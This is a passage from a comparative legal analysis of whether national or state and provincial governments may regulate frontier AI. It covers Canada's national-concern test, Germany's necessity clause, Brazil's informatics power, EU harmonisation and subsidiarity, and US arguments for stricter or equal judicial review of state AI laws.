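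The leading case is about carbon pricing. In 2018 Parliament passed an act that imposed charges on fuel and industrial greenhouse gas emissions, but only in provinces whose own pricing was missing or too lenient. Saskatchewan, Ontario and Alberta asked their courts of appeal whether the act was constitutional, and only Alberta's court found it unconstitutional. Six of the nine judges of the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the act in *References re Greenhouse Gas Pollution Pricing Act* (2021).

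Chief Justice Richard Wagner's majority opinion, printed in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada Supreme Court Reports* (2021), requires the federal government to prove its case in three steps:

1. The matter must concern the whole country enough to deserve consideration.
2. It must be specific and different in kind from provincial matters, and the provinces must be unable to deal with it.
3. The harm of leaving Parliament powerless must outweigh the loss of provincial autonomy.

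The provinces are "unable" to deal with a matter only if three things are true. They must lack the constitutional power to pass the law, alone or together. Leaving out one province must endanger the scheme in the others. And a province's failure to act must have grave consequences for people outside it. A serious risk of future harm counts as a grave consequence, but the extra expense of overlapping rules does not, so the American industry's complaint about a costly patchwork would not satisfy this part of the test.

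Wagner found that carbon pricing met all three conditions. The provinces could agree on a minimum price, but any of them could later withdraw, and none could bind the others. If one province refused to set a price, businesses could shift their emissions there and cancel out reductions elsewhere. The resulting climate change would do serious damage across the country, especially in the Arctic and on the coasts.

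The Court has rarely accepted such claims. In 1976 most of its judges rejected "inflation" as a matter of national concern because it combined many subjects, including wages, prices and profits. In 1980 the Court rejected a claim over the brewing and labelling of beer. Two years later it rejected one over the treatment of drug dependency, because a province that failed to provide clinics would not endanger its neighbours. It accepted a claim over pollution from dumping at sea in 1988, and in 1993 it agreed that atomic energy was a national concern because an accident could be catastrophic for other provinces and countries.

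### Would AI development be a national concern?

Artificial intelligence as a whole includes hiring software, medical devices and tools for schools, so it would probably fail the test for the same reason as inflation. Parliament would have a better chance with a narrow subject, such as minimum security standards for the weights of frontier models.

Suppose Ontario required strong security and Alberta did not. A developer could train its model in Alberta, and thieves who stole the weights there could use them to attack a hospital in Toronto. The provinces could agree on a common standard, but Alberta could abandon it later. The atomic energy decision would help Parliament defend a federal law, because both involve the danger of a catastrophe that starts in one province and harms people in others.

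The federal government would still need evidence, because a province could dispute how likely an AI catastrophe is. In the carbon case, every party accepted that climate change was an existential challenge. A duty to publish a safety framework would also be harder to defend than a security standard, because the government would have to show that one province's failure to require publication could gravely harm people elsewhere.

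Canada's Parliament might not need the national-concern doctrine to regulate AI. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld federal controls on toxic substances under Parliament's power over criminal law. The government's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act relied on a different power, over trade between provinces and with other countries. The bill died when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025, so no court considered whether the trade power was enough.

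### The dissenting judges' fears for the provinces

Justice Russell Brown thought the carbon act was self-contradictory, because it applied only where a province had not set a high enough price and so presupposed that provinces had the power to set one. He also thought the problem was divisible, because officials can trace emissions to the province that produced them and regulate them there. He warned of "supervisory federalism", in which provinces may use their own powers only as the federal government permits. He feared that Parliament could turn health care or natural resources into a national matter simply by writing minimum standards.

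Justice Malcolm Rowe agreed with Brown and described national concern as a power of last resort. Justice Suzanne Côté accepted the majority's test but thought the act let the federal cabinet rewrite too much of it. The cabinet's power over the scheme was broad enough for it to end the consumer fuel charge by regulation in 2025.

On Brown's reasoning, Canada does not need a federal security standard because Alberta can regulate laboratories in Alberta. Wagner would answer that Ontario cannot make Alberta regulate them. That answer is convincing when one insecure laboratory could harm the whole country, but it is much weaker for ordinary consumer rules, where a province that chooses badly mostly harms its own residents.

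Brown's fear about minimum standards is reasonable, because a finding of national concern is permanent. But the majority's test limits the danger by requiring a narrow subject and grave harm to people outside the province. Provinces also keep some power over the same activity, although federal law prevails in a conflict. Under the carbon act, they could design their own pricing schemes if those were strict enough, much as American states can go beyond a federal minimum.

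### Germany's nuclear and genetic engineering clauses

Article 73 of Germany's constitution, the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany* (1949), gives the federation exclusive power to legislate on the peaceful use of nuclear energy, including the construction of plants, protection from radiation and the disposal of waste. A state can legislate on these matters only if a federal statute expressly allows it. The federation does not have to show that an accident in one state would harm people in another before it legislates.

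Genetic modification is a concurrent subject under Article 74, so the states can regulate it to the extent that the federation has not. Under Article 72(2), the federation may legislate on this and nine other subjects only if a federal rule is necessary, in the national interest, to create equivalent living conditions throughout the country or to preserve its legal or economic unity.

Before 1994, the Basic Law required only a "need" for federal legislation, and the Federal Constitutional Court left it almost entirely to the federal legislature to judge whether that need existed. A 1994 amendment changed the wording to "necessary" and gave state governments and parliaments a way to challenge federal laws on this ground.

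The Court enforced the new wording in 2002, when Bavaria challenged a federal law on the training of geriatric nurses. It held that judges must review whether a federal law is necessary, and it explained what each of the three aims requires:

- **Equivalent living conditions:** conditions in the states have drifted apart enough to damage the country's social fabric, or are clearly starting to.
- **Legal unity:** differences between state laws cause problems that neither the federation nor the states can accept.
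- **Economic unity:** different state rules, or a failure by states to act, would considerably harm the national economy.

A general preference for uniform rules does not meet any of these standards. The Court still upheld the rules on nurses because a common qualification protected economic unity. It struck down the rules on nursing assistants because their work was not a health profession and so fell outside the federal power.

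Under the stricter review, the Court struck down a federal ban on university tuition fees in 2005. In 2015, after a challenge by Hamburg, it also struck down a federal allowance of €150 a month for parents who did not use public childcare. Only some states already paid a similar benefit, but the Court did not think this difference made a federal payment necessary.

In 2010, by contrast, the Court upheld federal genetic engineering rules that Saxony-Anhalt had challenged, including a public register of fields with modified crops. It held that federal power over genetic engineering covers plants and animals as well as people. Germany had amended the Basic Law in 2006 to free many concurrent subjects from the necessity condition and move nuclear energy to the exclusive list. The federation can therefore regulate reactors without showing that its laws are necessary, but it must still show this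 for genetic engineering laws.

The Basic Law does not name AI. A federal law on frontier developers would probably count as economic regulation, a subject to which the necessity condition still applies. If the federation required security audits, it could argue that one state's lax rules would endanger the whole economy, and it would not have to wait for the states to pass conflicting laws. But it would need more evidence than Congress would need to defend the same law under the Commerce Clause. In practice, EU law now leaves both the federation and its states little room to write such rules.

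### Brazil's power over informatics

Article 22 of Brazil's 1988 constitution gives the national government sole power to legislate on "informatics", along with energy and telecommunications. Computing was already a matter of national policy, and a 1984 law had reserved part of the market for Brazilian computer makers. The word "informatics" is broad enough to include AI models. States can legislate on particular questions within these subjects only if Congress authorises them in a special kind of statute.

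No court appears to have decided whether this clause invalidates a state AI law. The closest precedent concerns laws in several states that required mobile phone companies to block signals around prisons, so that inmates could not organise crimes by phone. In 2016 the Supreme Federal Court struck down the laws because only the union could regulate telecommunications. If the Court read "informatics" as strictly, a state could not require a developer to secure its model weights, even to prevent a serious crime.

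However, Article 24 gives states and the union shared responsibility for consumer protection, the environment, education, science and technology. The union sets general rules on these subjects, and a state can legislate fully until it does. A later federal rule suspends any state law that contradicts it. The result of a case can therefore depend on whether judges classify a law as regulating informatics or consumer protection.

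In May 2025 Goiás, a state in central Brazil, tested the limits of state power with an AI law. The law creates supervised test programmes, provides for AI to be taught in state schools and sets out plans for a public computing centre. The state's attorney general defended it in Oliveira's *Nota Técnica Lei Complementar estadual nº 205* (2025). He accepted that a general, binding regime for AI was the union's responsibility, but said that Goiás was only promoting innovation and governing its own use of AI. He did not mention the informatics clause, the basis for the most obvious objection to the law.

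His defence is strong for most of these measures. The law directs state agencies to prefer open-source AI, for example, and in 2015 the Supreme Federal Court upheld a similar preference for free software in Rio Grande do Sul. But the Goiás law also gives people a right to know when a system makes automated decisions about them. That right is separate from the rules on public services, so it seems to bind private companies too. The state could defend it as consumer protection, while a company could argue that it regulates informatics.

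Oliveira also argued that the Supreme Federal Court presumes state laws valid when no federal law conflicts with them or fully covers the subject. This helped Goiás, because a national AI bill was still pending when he wrote. He claimed that even a new federal law would leave the state's law fully valid. That is too confident, because Congress could pass general rules that contradict the state's provisions on automated decisions.

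Leonardo David Quintiliano, a Brazilian legal scholar, expects several levels of government to regulate AI and thinks they will have to coordinate, according to a summary from CONPEDI, a Brazilian association for legal research. Brazil's states have a good claim to regulate their own agencies and protect consumers, but the informatics clause leaves them a poor claim to copy California's SB 53.

### The EU AI Act and national restrictions

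The EU's members are sovereign states that have delegated some powers by treaty, so they are only partly comparable to California or Ontario. A member can leave the EU, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, while an American state cannot lawfully secede on its own.

The EU had no treaty clause on AI when it adopted the AI Act in 2024. It relied mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets it harmonise national laws so that the internal market works properly. It used a separate power over data protection for certain rules on police use of AI, such as facial recognition.

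Article 114 lets the EU pass laws that genuinely improve the internal market, but it is not a general power to regulate business. Such laws can prevent future trade barriers if those barriers are likely. In 2000 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a broad ban on tobacco advertising that covered posters, cinema advertisements and ashtrays in cafés. The EU had argued that national rules differed, but the Court said that differences and an abstract risk of trade barriers were not enough.

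The AI Act fits this test fairly well. A developer in Paris sells the same model in Berlin and Madrid, so 27 different sets of technical duties could easily obstruct its trade. Few countries had passed AI laws when the European Commission proposed the act in 2021, so the barriers were mostly predicted, but companies were already selling AI across borders.

The AI Act's preamble says that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the act expressly authorises it. The act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. It presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. If France copied Illinois and required yearly audits of Mistral, the Paris company that trains large general-purpose models, the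 requirement would probably be unlawful, because it would add a national condition where the EU has set a common rule.

Member states can still restrict facial recognition in public places more tightly than the AI Act does, protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, and legislate on subjects that the act does not harmonise. Italy passed an AI law in 2025 that made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes but stated that it added no duties for AI systems and general-purpose models beyond those in the act.

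In the EU, national security is the responsibility of the member states. The AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Member states use national security to keep control, whereas in the United States it gives the central government one of its best arguments for taking control.

Another exception in Article 114 resembles California's waiver for car emissions. A country can ask the Commission to approve a stricter new rule if it has new scientific evidence about the environment or the workplace and a problem specific to that country. Austria sought approval for a law that would have banned genetically modified crops in the province of Upper Austria. The Commission refused because it saw neither new evidence nor a problem specific to the province, and the Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007. France would have similar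 difficulty with a rule on AI catastrophes, which threaten every member state and are not mainly a workplace or environmental problem.

In 2015 the EU gave back some of this power by changing its law to let member states restrict the growing of genetically modified crops on their own territory. That was easier than it would be for AI, because a government can keep a crop out of its fields without changing what farmers plant elsewhere.

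### Subsidiarity as a check on the union

Even when the treaties give the EU a shared power, it must respect the principle of subsidiarity in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union. It may act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's scale or effects. This principle resembles Oates's guide to assigning tasks among governments. A common rule on frontier models would satisfy the subsidiarity test more easily than an EU rule on how teachers use chatbots.

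National parliaments can object within eight weeks of receiving a draft law. Each country has two votes, and if objections reach a third of all votes, the European Commission must reconsider its proposal, though it can keep it. Objections reached that threshold for proposals on the right to strike in 2012, a European prosecutor in 2013 and workers posted abroad in 2016. The Commission withdrew the first and kept the other two.

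Governments can also sue after a law passes, but the Court of Justice appears never to have struck down an EU law for breaching subsidiarity. It mostly checks whether the EU institutions gave plausible reasons. Its review is therefore much more lenient than the German court's review of necessity, although both courts consider whether the larger government needs to act.

### Is spillover a condition or a limit?

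A constitution can allow the national government to act only when a local choice affects people elsewhere. It can also prohibit states from burdening outsiders too heavily.

| System | Condition of central power? | Limit on local power? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes, for matters of national concern | Partly: provinces may not aim their laws at rights outside their borders |
| Germany | Partly, through the necessity test; not for nuclear energy | Only weakly, through a general duty of loyalty within the federation |
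| Brazil | No: the union controls informatics whatever the effects | No: the limit depends on the subject |
| European Union | Yes, through the internal-market power and subsidiarity | Yes: countries may not put unjustified barriers in the way of trade |
| United States | Only loosely, through the Commerce Clause | Yes, through the dormant Commerce Clause |

In 1984 Canada's Supreme Court applied the limit on provincial power to strike down a Newfoundland law taking back water rights that the province had leased to a power company. The Court held that the law's real aim was to deprive Quebec's public utility of electricity under an existing contract. The European limit is broader. In 1979 the Court of Justice stopped Germany from excluding a French blackcurrant liqueur for containing too little alcohol, because a label could have informed drinkers just as well.

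Canada's national-concern test is best suited to cases where a province does too little, such as leaving model weights unprotected. It lets Parliament step in when the province's inaction could gravely harm people elsewhere. A Canadian government could not use the test to take over a subject merely because one province's strict rules were expensive for companies in another. The dormant Commerce Clause is suited to that kind of problem, where a state regulates too much and imposes costs on outsiders.

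## Should courts review state AI rules more strictly than federal ones?

Courts are stricter with states in some respects. They apply the dormant Commerce Clause only to states, and they defer to Congress on national security and immigration. They treat state and federal rules alike for most individual rights. Some scholars want stricter review of state rules because those rules burden people outside the state, while others want stricter review of federal rules because hardly anyone can escape them.

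### Outsiders who cannot vote

The main argument for stricter review of states comes from a footnote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *S.C. State Highway Dept. v. Barnwell Bros., Inc* (1938). Its reasoning has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Legislators are more careful with a costly law when the people who pay for it can vote them out.
2. When the costs fall mainly on people in other states, those people have no vote against the legislators responsible.
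3. Courts should therefore examine such a law more closely than one whose costs fall on the state's own voters.

South Carolina had banned trucks wider than 90 inches or heavier than 20,000 pounds. Every other state allowed 96 inches, and at least 85 percent of the trucks that carried goods between states were that wide and exceeded the weight limit when loaded. A trial court blocked the law on the main highways because it would have kept much of this traffic out of the state. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, despite its footnote. Justice Harlan Fiske Stone explained that the law also burdened many shippers inside South Carolina, which made abuse less likely. He also stressed that the state built and owned its highways.

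Local voters can protect outsiders from an AI rule in the same way. If New York required an extra month of testing before each release, New Yorkers would wait as long as people in Ohio, and they could complain to their own legislators. But this protection fails when a rule benefits residents on balance and harms everyone else. The hypothetical testing rule discussed earlier left residents slightly better off and everyone else much worse off, so residents had no reason to oppose it.

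Outsiders may also want the rule. The hypothetical security rule helped other states far more than it burdened them. If judges were suspicious of every law with large effects in other states, they would endanger the laws that help outsiders most. The voting argument therefore supports stricter review only when a law harms outsiders more than it helps them.

*The benefits of living under someone else's law* (2015), a post on the legal blog Balkinization, points out that state laws very often affect people who have no vote in the state. Wisconsin, for example, refuses to do business with companies that violate federal labour law. If the lack of a vote were enough to justify closer review, judges would have to review much of state legislation more closely.

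Some outsiders also have political influence without a vote. *Political Bargaining and Judicial Intervention in Constitutional and Antitrust Federalism* proposes that judges decide how far to intervene by looking at the incentives of powerful groups in state and local lawmaking. A frontier developer can lobby New York legislators, and New York dropped its proposed ban on releasing models with an "unreasonable" risk after companies opposed the bill. A user in Ohio may never learn that a New York rule delayed a product. Under this approach, a judge should worry more about users than about developers, although developers are far more likely to sue.

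### Frazier's case for federal control

Frazier (2025) applied the voting argument to AI in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier*, presented to a House subcommittee eleven days before Governor Newsom signed SB 53. He argued that frontier models affect the whole country's security and economy. As in his article on extraterritoriality, he reasoned that developers cannot train a separate model for each state. He added that one state's rules therefore shape the model people elsewhere get, though they never consented to those rules. He concluded that only the federal government may regulate frontier development, while states may regulate how people use AI within their borders.

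Frazier contrasted state training rules with California's pork law. He wrote that "a pig is a pig", but that a model trained under one state's rules differs from one trained under another's. The contrast does not apply to the three frontier laws, which do not dictate how a developer trains its model.

Frazier is also one-sided about the stakes. He said that delaying advanced AI would deny Americans the greatest driver of human flourishing yet, which makes a bad state rule look very harmful. But he also warned that AI has made biological weapons easier to build. If a state rule reduced that danger, people in other states would benefit too, even though they had no vote on it.

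He added that Virginia had about a fifth of the country's population at the founding and no more authority than Delaware. That is true, but California does not claim more authority than Delaware, since either state may regulate models offered to its residents. California has more influence because developers would lose more by leaving its market.

Frazier's premises, even if all were right, would not support his conclusion that states must stay out of frontier development. In *Barnwell*, Stone wrote that states may regulate some matters that affect interstate commerce until Congress acts. Frazier does not propose a test for judges to apply to state laws. He wants Congress to act, and it could do so without courts changing how they review those laws.

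### Madison on factions

In *Federalist* No. 10 (1787), an essay defending the proposed constitution, James Madison gave another reason to distrust smaller governments. He worried about factions, groups united by an interest opposed to other people's rights or to the common good. In a small republic, one faction can more easily become a majority and carry out its plans. A larger republic takes in "a greater variety of parties and interests," which he thought made an oppressive majority less likely. If courts should be strictest where oppression is most likely, they should review state laws more strictly than federal ones, and city laws most strictly of all.

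Modern states are not small by Madison's standards. California has about 39 million people, ten times as many as the whole country had in 1790. Madison also worried mainly about majority factions, because he thought voters could defeat minority ones. In AI policy, a few rich companies may be the more serious danger, and they might find it easier to win over one federal agency than fifty legislatures.

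Legislators in a state with few laboratories can still burden developers at little political risk. Illinois's House passed SB 315 with no votes against it. That does not prove a faction was behind the bill, since a sensible safety law could also pass without opposition. Madison's argument would be stronger against a law that a city or state wrote to punish one unpopular company.

### Holmes and Levmore on danger from the states

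Oliver Wendell Holmes, a Supreme Court justice from 1902 to 1932, thought the country would survive if judges could no longer strike down acts of Congress. But he said "I do think the Union would be imperiled" if they could not strike down state laws. *The Dormant Coordination Clause* (Greve 2014) quotes Holmes to show that even a judge who usually deferred to legislatures thought courts needed this power.

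Holmes reasons that state legislators serve their own states and will often damage trade between states, so courts must be able to strike down state laws. He does not conclude that courts should do so often. When the Court struck down New York's ten-hour limit on bakers' working days in *Lochner v. New York* (1905), Holmes dissented, partly because a reasonable person might think the limit good for health. He might well have seen frontier safety laws the same way. New York and Illinois also copied most of California's text, so their laws hardly threaten the union. Contradictory orders to developers from two states would come closer to the danger he had in mind.

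A state can also profit at outsiders' expense without discriminating against them. Saul Levmore's *Interstate Exploitation and Judicial Intervention* (1983) analyses this problem. Competing businesses cannot charge much more than their costs, but a state that controls most of a product's supply can act for all of them, like a monopolist, and make buyers elsewhere pay more. Those buyers cannot vote in that state, so judges have a reason to intervene. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that raised the price of raisins. California grew almost all the country's raisins and sent more than 90 percent of them out of the state. Greve complains that the Court has largely ignored this kind of exploitation since.

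California has some of the same power over AI, because so many leading laboratories are there. If it charged them five cents for every dollar of their American sales and they passed the charge on to customers, customers in other states would pay about 88 percent of the money, assuming sales followed population, and California would spend all of it. None of the frontier laws lets the state take a percentage of sales, so Levmore's concern would justify closer review of an AI tax much more readily than of a safety framework.

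### A federal rule is harder to escape

Those who would be stricter with Congress start from the cost of leaving:

1. A state that imposes too heavy a burden may lose people and businesses, so its legislators have a reason to reconsider.
2. Congress feels much less of this pressure, because leaving the country costs far more than leaving a state.
3. Judges should be strictest where the pressure is weakest, so they should review federal rules more strictly than state ones.

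The second premise is right for frontier developers. The first is weaker, because developers can leave a small state much more easily than they can leave California. The threat of losing them therefore constrains some state legislatures much more than others.

The conclusion also leaves out voting. Ohioans who would pay for a federal testing rule can vote for Congress, though each vote has little effect. But a mistake in federal law is harder to detect. If Congress banned all training above 10^27 operations, no state could allow it and show whether the ban was necessary. Frazier suggests that states add expiry dates and regular independent evaluations to their AI laws. These safeguards would be even more useful in federal law, which is hard to escape.

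### What Epstein, Somin and Been ask of judges

Not all writers who value exit, the ability to leave a state, want a tougher test for federal laws. In *Exit Rights Under Federalism*, Epstein (1992) describes exit as a form of self-help, since an owner who can leave does not need to win a lawsuit. He asks state and federal courts to stop states from destroying that protection. A state would weaken it by charging an AI company to leave, or by continuing to regulate the company after it had moved its staff and dropped its local customers. Read literally, SB 53 would continue to regulate such a company, because the act applies even without any contact with California. Epstein's argument is a good reason to read it more narrowly.

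In *How Judicial Review Can Help Empower People to Vote with Their Feet*, Somin argues that judges should restrict both levels of government. Judges would read Congress's commerce power more narrowly and limit federal grants to states, giving states more room to differ and more reason to compete for residents. They would also protect people's freedom to move between states, as the Supreme Court did in 1941 when it struck down a California law against bringing poor people into the state. Somin also wants stronger property rights, partly because strict zoning makes housing scarce where people want to live.

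A narrower commerce power would probably not prevent Congress from regulating frontier developers. Somin objects to rulings such as *Raich*, which let Congress ban marijuana grown at home for personal use, but OpenAI sells access to its models in every state. His approach might protect a researcher who trained a model at home and never shared it, although hardly anyone could afford to train a frontier model that way.

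He also warns that governments afraid to tax movable property may exploit property that cannot move. A finished data centre is an obvious target. Its owner can no longer go elsewhere, which justifies closer review of how a state or county treats it.

Vicki Been drew the opposite lesson for towns in *"Exit" as a Constraint on Land Use Exactions* (1991). An exaction is something a government demands from a builder in return for a permit. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), for example, a family could replace its beach house only if it let the public walk across its beach. The Supreme Court struck down the condition because it did not serve the commission's reason for regulating the house. Been argued that courts have less need to examine such demands closely because competition already restrains them. A town that asks for too much will lose builders to other towns.

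Her argument works well for a company still choosing where to put a data centre, but not for one that has already built it. A judge would therefore have to consider when a county made its demand as well as how large the demand was.

### Greve's warning about cartels

*The State of Competitive Federalism* (Greve, 2024) argues that states dislike competition as much as businesses do. A state with expensive policies may lose residents and companies, so its leaders ask the federal government to impose the same costs on rival states, which Greve calls "cartel federalism". One of his examples is child labour. In the early twentieth century, states with strict limits wanted a federal law that would remove the advantage of producers in more lenient states. The Supreme Court struck down the first federal law in 1918, and Congress did not pass a lasting one until 1938.

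The example also shows why people support such laws. Greve notes that every state already banned some child labour and that the practice had almost disappeared by 1938. But children still working in lenient states needed protection. The cartel he describes could also be seen as an agreement to stop a race to the bottom.

Greve's theory explains only some of the politics of AI. It fits Governor Pritzker's request that Congress pass a law similar to Illinois's, which would put the same duties on developers everywhere. However, New York's law already covers Texas developers that serve New Yorkers, so it gives Texas laboratories little advantage for a federal law to remove. The industry and the White House have pushed hardest for one national rule, while many state officials have opposed preemption. The theory would fit better if New York regulated only laboratories on its own territory and then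 asked Congress to impose the same rules on laboratories in New Jersey.

Greve thinks *Pork Producers* encourages states to attack one another, and he wants courts to protect free movement between states and stop each state from governing its neighbours. Law & Liberty's *No Exit* explains that his book *The Upside-Down Constitution* treats the freedom to leave a state as fundamental to the constitution's structure. He prefers courts to Congress for this work because judges can remove a barrier but cannot easily write a detailed national code. For AI, that limit is also a weakness, because a court cannot supply the safety rule that a lax state has failed to pass.

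### Laycock on moving and rights

Laycock, in *Voting with your feet is no substitute for constitutional rights*, rejects some writers' suggestion that courts can protect rights less vigorously in a federation because unhappy people can move. Moving can break up families and cost people their jobs. He writes that Black Americans who left the South in search of equal treatment were free to go but should never have had to. Protecting a right everywhere can also give people more places to live. Laycock cites a Jewish law professor who said that the Supreme Court's school prayer decisions let families like his move from Brooklyn to much smaller communities.

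According to Laycock, Epstein agrees that federalism is not enough "without the rigorous enforcement of substantive individual rights". Their disagreement with other supporters of federalism is therefore about which rights deserve protection, and people's ability to leave a state cannot settle that.

Laycock's reasoning applies to a frontier developer's free-speech claims, even though a company has no family to uproot. If California makes a company publish opinions that it has a right to withhold, the company should not have to give up its Californian customers to exercise that right. By the same reasoning, a duty that does not violate free speech does not become a violation because the company cannot afford to leave.

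### The same review for both, or a decision by Congress

The simplest argument for reviewing state and federal rules equally strictly is O'Connor's in *Adarand*, that rights belong to individuals whichever government acts. It is convincing for free speech, because a developer forced to publish a statement is no better off if Congress, rather than a state, wrote the requirement. But the argument does not apply to the dormant Commerce Clause, which protects trade between states.

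A second argument, which Gorsuch made in *Pork Producers*, is that judges cannot sensibly weigh costs and benefits of very different kinds and should leave the choice to elected legislators. Stone had already written in *Barnwell* that Congress should decide when a state's interests must give way to those of national commerce.

The difficulty is serious for rules against AI catastrophes. Suppose an audit requirement costs $50 million a year and is meant to prevent an incident that would do $10 billion of damage. The audits are worth the money if they lower the yearly chance of that incident by more than half a percentage point, but no judge could work out whether they lower it by one point or by a tenth of a point. A trial might establish the cost fairly precisely but leave the benefit almost as uncertain as before. This uncertainty is a reason to defer to both Congress and the states.

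Those who would leave state laws to Congress add that Congress represents people in every state and can preempt a bad state law. Epstein (2022), in *Market Competition as a Constitutional Virtue*, replies that Congress will rarely do so, and Greve says that leaving the problem to Congress "amounts to leaving it undone." Congress's record on AI supports them so far, because it has debated preemption since 2025 without passing a law. But legislators may also decline to act because they approve of the states' laws, as some senators may have done when they rejected the moratorium.

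Congress can also overrule the courts here, because it may allow a state burden on interstate commerce that judges would otherwise strike down. A ruling on Illinois's audits therefore decides whether developers must seek a federal law to displace them or Illinois must seek one to restore them. Developers have lobbyists in Washington and Illinois has representatives there, while the future victims of an AI attack do not yet know who they are. This imbalance favours upholding a safety rule when its costs and benefits are unclear.

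### Exit and spillover together

The cost of leaving a rule and its effects on outsiders can vary independently. These four invented AI rules show the combinations:

| | Mostly local effects | Large effects in other states |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier to leave** | A county's noise limit for new data centres | New York's security standard for laboratories in the state |
| **Harder to leave** | California's limits on what chatbots tell children there | California's training standard for any model offered to Californians |

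A company that dislikes the noise limit can build in the next county, so neither exit nor spillover gives a judge much reason to intervene. The New York laboratory standard is also fairly easy to escape, because a developer could move to New Jersey and keep most of its staff. People elsewhere would suffer if the standard were too weak or the laboratory moved to avoid it, but stricter review would not help with either problem.

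A developer that left California to avoid its limits on chatbots would lose many customers. But it could stay and apply the limits only to users in California, who would bear most of the inconvenience and can vote there. Courts therefore don't need to review the limits more strictly just because a state imposed them, although the limits must still respect free speech.

The training standard gives the best case for stricter review. It applies to any model offered in California, so a developer could not avoid it by moving its laboratory to Texas, and would not want to give up California's customers. If the developer could not afford a second model, people in Ohio would get the Californian one. The standard could therefore be an example of what Schmitt, a law professor at the University of Dayton, calls "indirect extraterritorial legislation", a rule that formally covers only local conduct but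 lets one state govern others.

The difficulty of leaving a state cannot by itself justify reviewing state rules more strictly than federal ones. By that reasoning, courts would have to review federal rules even more strictly, since leaving the country is much harder. The California training standard differs from an identical federal one in that people in Ohio have no vote in California.

Exit cost still matters because it helps explain how California's standard reaches Ohio. If the developer could cheaply leave California or build a separate model for it, Ohioans could keep the existing model. A judge should therefore ask whether the developer can realistically separate the state's customers from everyone else. The state's population is a poorer guide, since Vermont's labels affected packages nationwide even though few people live there. Asking about separation instead of population would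 also avoid Gorsuch's objection in *Pork Producers* that voters in large states should not have less power than voters in small ones.

### Three meanings of "stricter"

Judges can make review stricter in three ways. They can change the test, which sets what a law has to achieve. They can change the burden of proof, which determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Or they can ask for more evidence before they accept a claim.

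*Barnwell* was lenient in all three ways. Stone asked only whether the truck limits were a reasonable means to safe and economical roads. He presumed that the facts supported the legislature, and he checked only whether its choice could have had a rational basis. A court can change one of the three without changing the others. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court applied the same test to Congress's law as to Texas's age checks, but it accepted Congress's predictions more readily because they concerned national security.

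*The Right to Compute*, a post in the newsletter Appleseed AI, mainly objects that rational basis review lets laws stand without evidence. It compares a judge who applies this test to an executive who upholds a manager's order to write every sales letter by hand, and who invents reasons for the order because the manager has no evidence that it will help. The post praises Montana's Right to Compute Act, which makes the government show that certain restrictions are necessary. But that act also changes the test and the burden of proof. A court could instead keep the lenient test and require a legislature to give its real reasons and some evidence for them.

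The burden of proof matters most for rare catastrophes, because the evidence will often be inconclusive. Under *Pike*, a developer loses unless it proves that a state law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive. Epstein (2022) would instead have courts make the government justify any departure from free competition. He would apply this test to federal as well as state laws, and he defends *Lochner*, whose approach the Supreme Court abandoned in 1937. He accepts genuine health and safety rules, such as the sanitary rules for bakeries that the *Lochner* Court left in place. But if his test required firm proof that audits prevent disasters, Illinois and Congress would probably both lose.

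Each argument supports a different change, and usually only for certain rules.

| Argument | Change it supports | Rules it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot vote | A test that counts costs and benefits in other states | State rules whose net cost falls on outsiders |
| Small governments are easier for a faction to control | More evidence that the stated aim is genuine | State or city rules aimed at a particular company |
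| States can exploit market power | The state must justify the charge | Taxes and fees that outsiders mostly pay |
| Federal rules are hard to escape | More evidence, and regular checks on whether the rule works | Broad federal limits on training or release |
| Rights belong to persons | The same test, burden and evidence for every government | Rules that restrict speech or other rights |
| Judges compare unlike interests badly, and Congress can correct states | The burden of proof stays with the challenger | Even-handed state rules with uncertain benefits |

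A court could combine some of these changes when reviewing California's hypothetical training standard. The developer would first have to prove that it could not make a separate model for California and that people elsewhere would bear most of the cost. California would then have to produce evidence of the standard's benefits, including those for people in other states. It would need more than a guess that the standard might help, but it would not have to prove that a catastrophe was likely, which nobody could do reliably.

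A challenge to Illinois's audits would probably not reach the second stage. A developer could easily show that it uses the same security controls in every state, but it would also have to show that the audits impose a substantial cost on people outside Illinois. If the main cost is an auditor's fee that a company with more than $500 million in revenue can easily pay, users in Ohio will hardly notice it.
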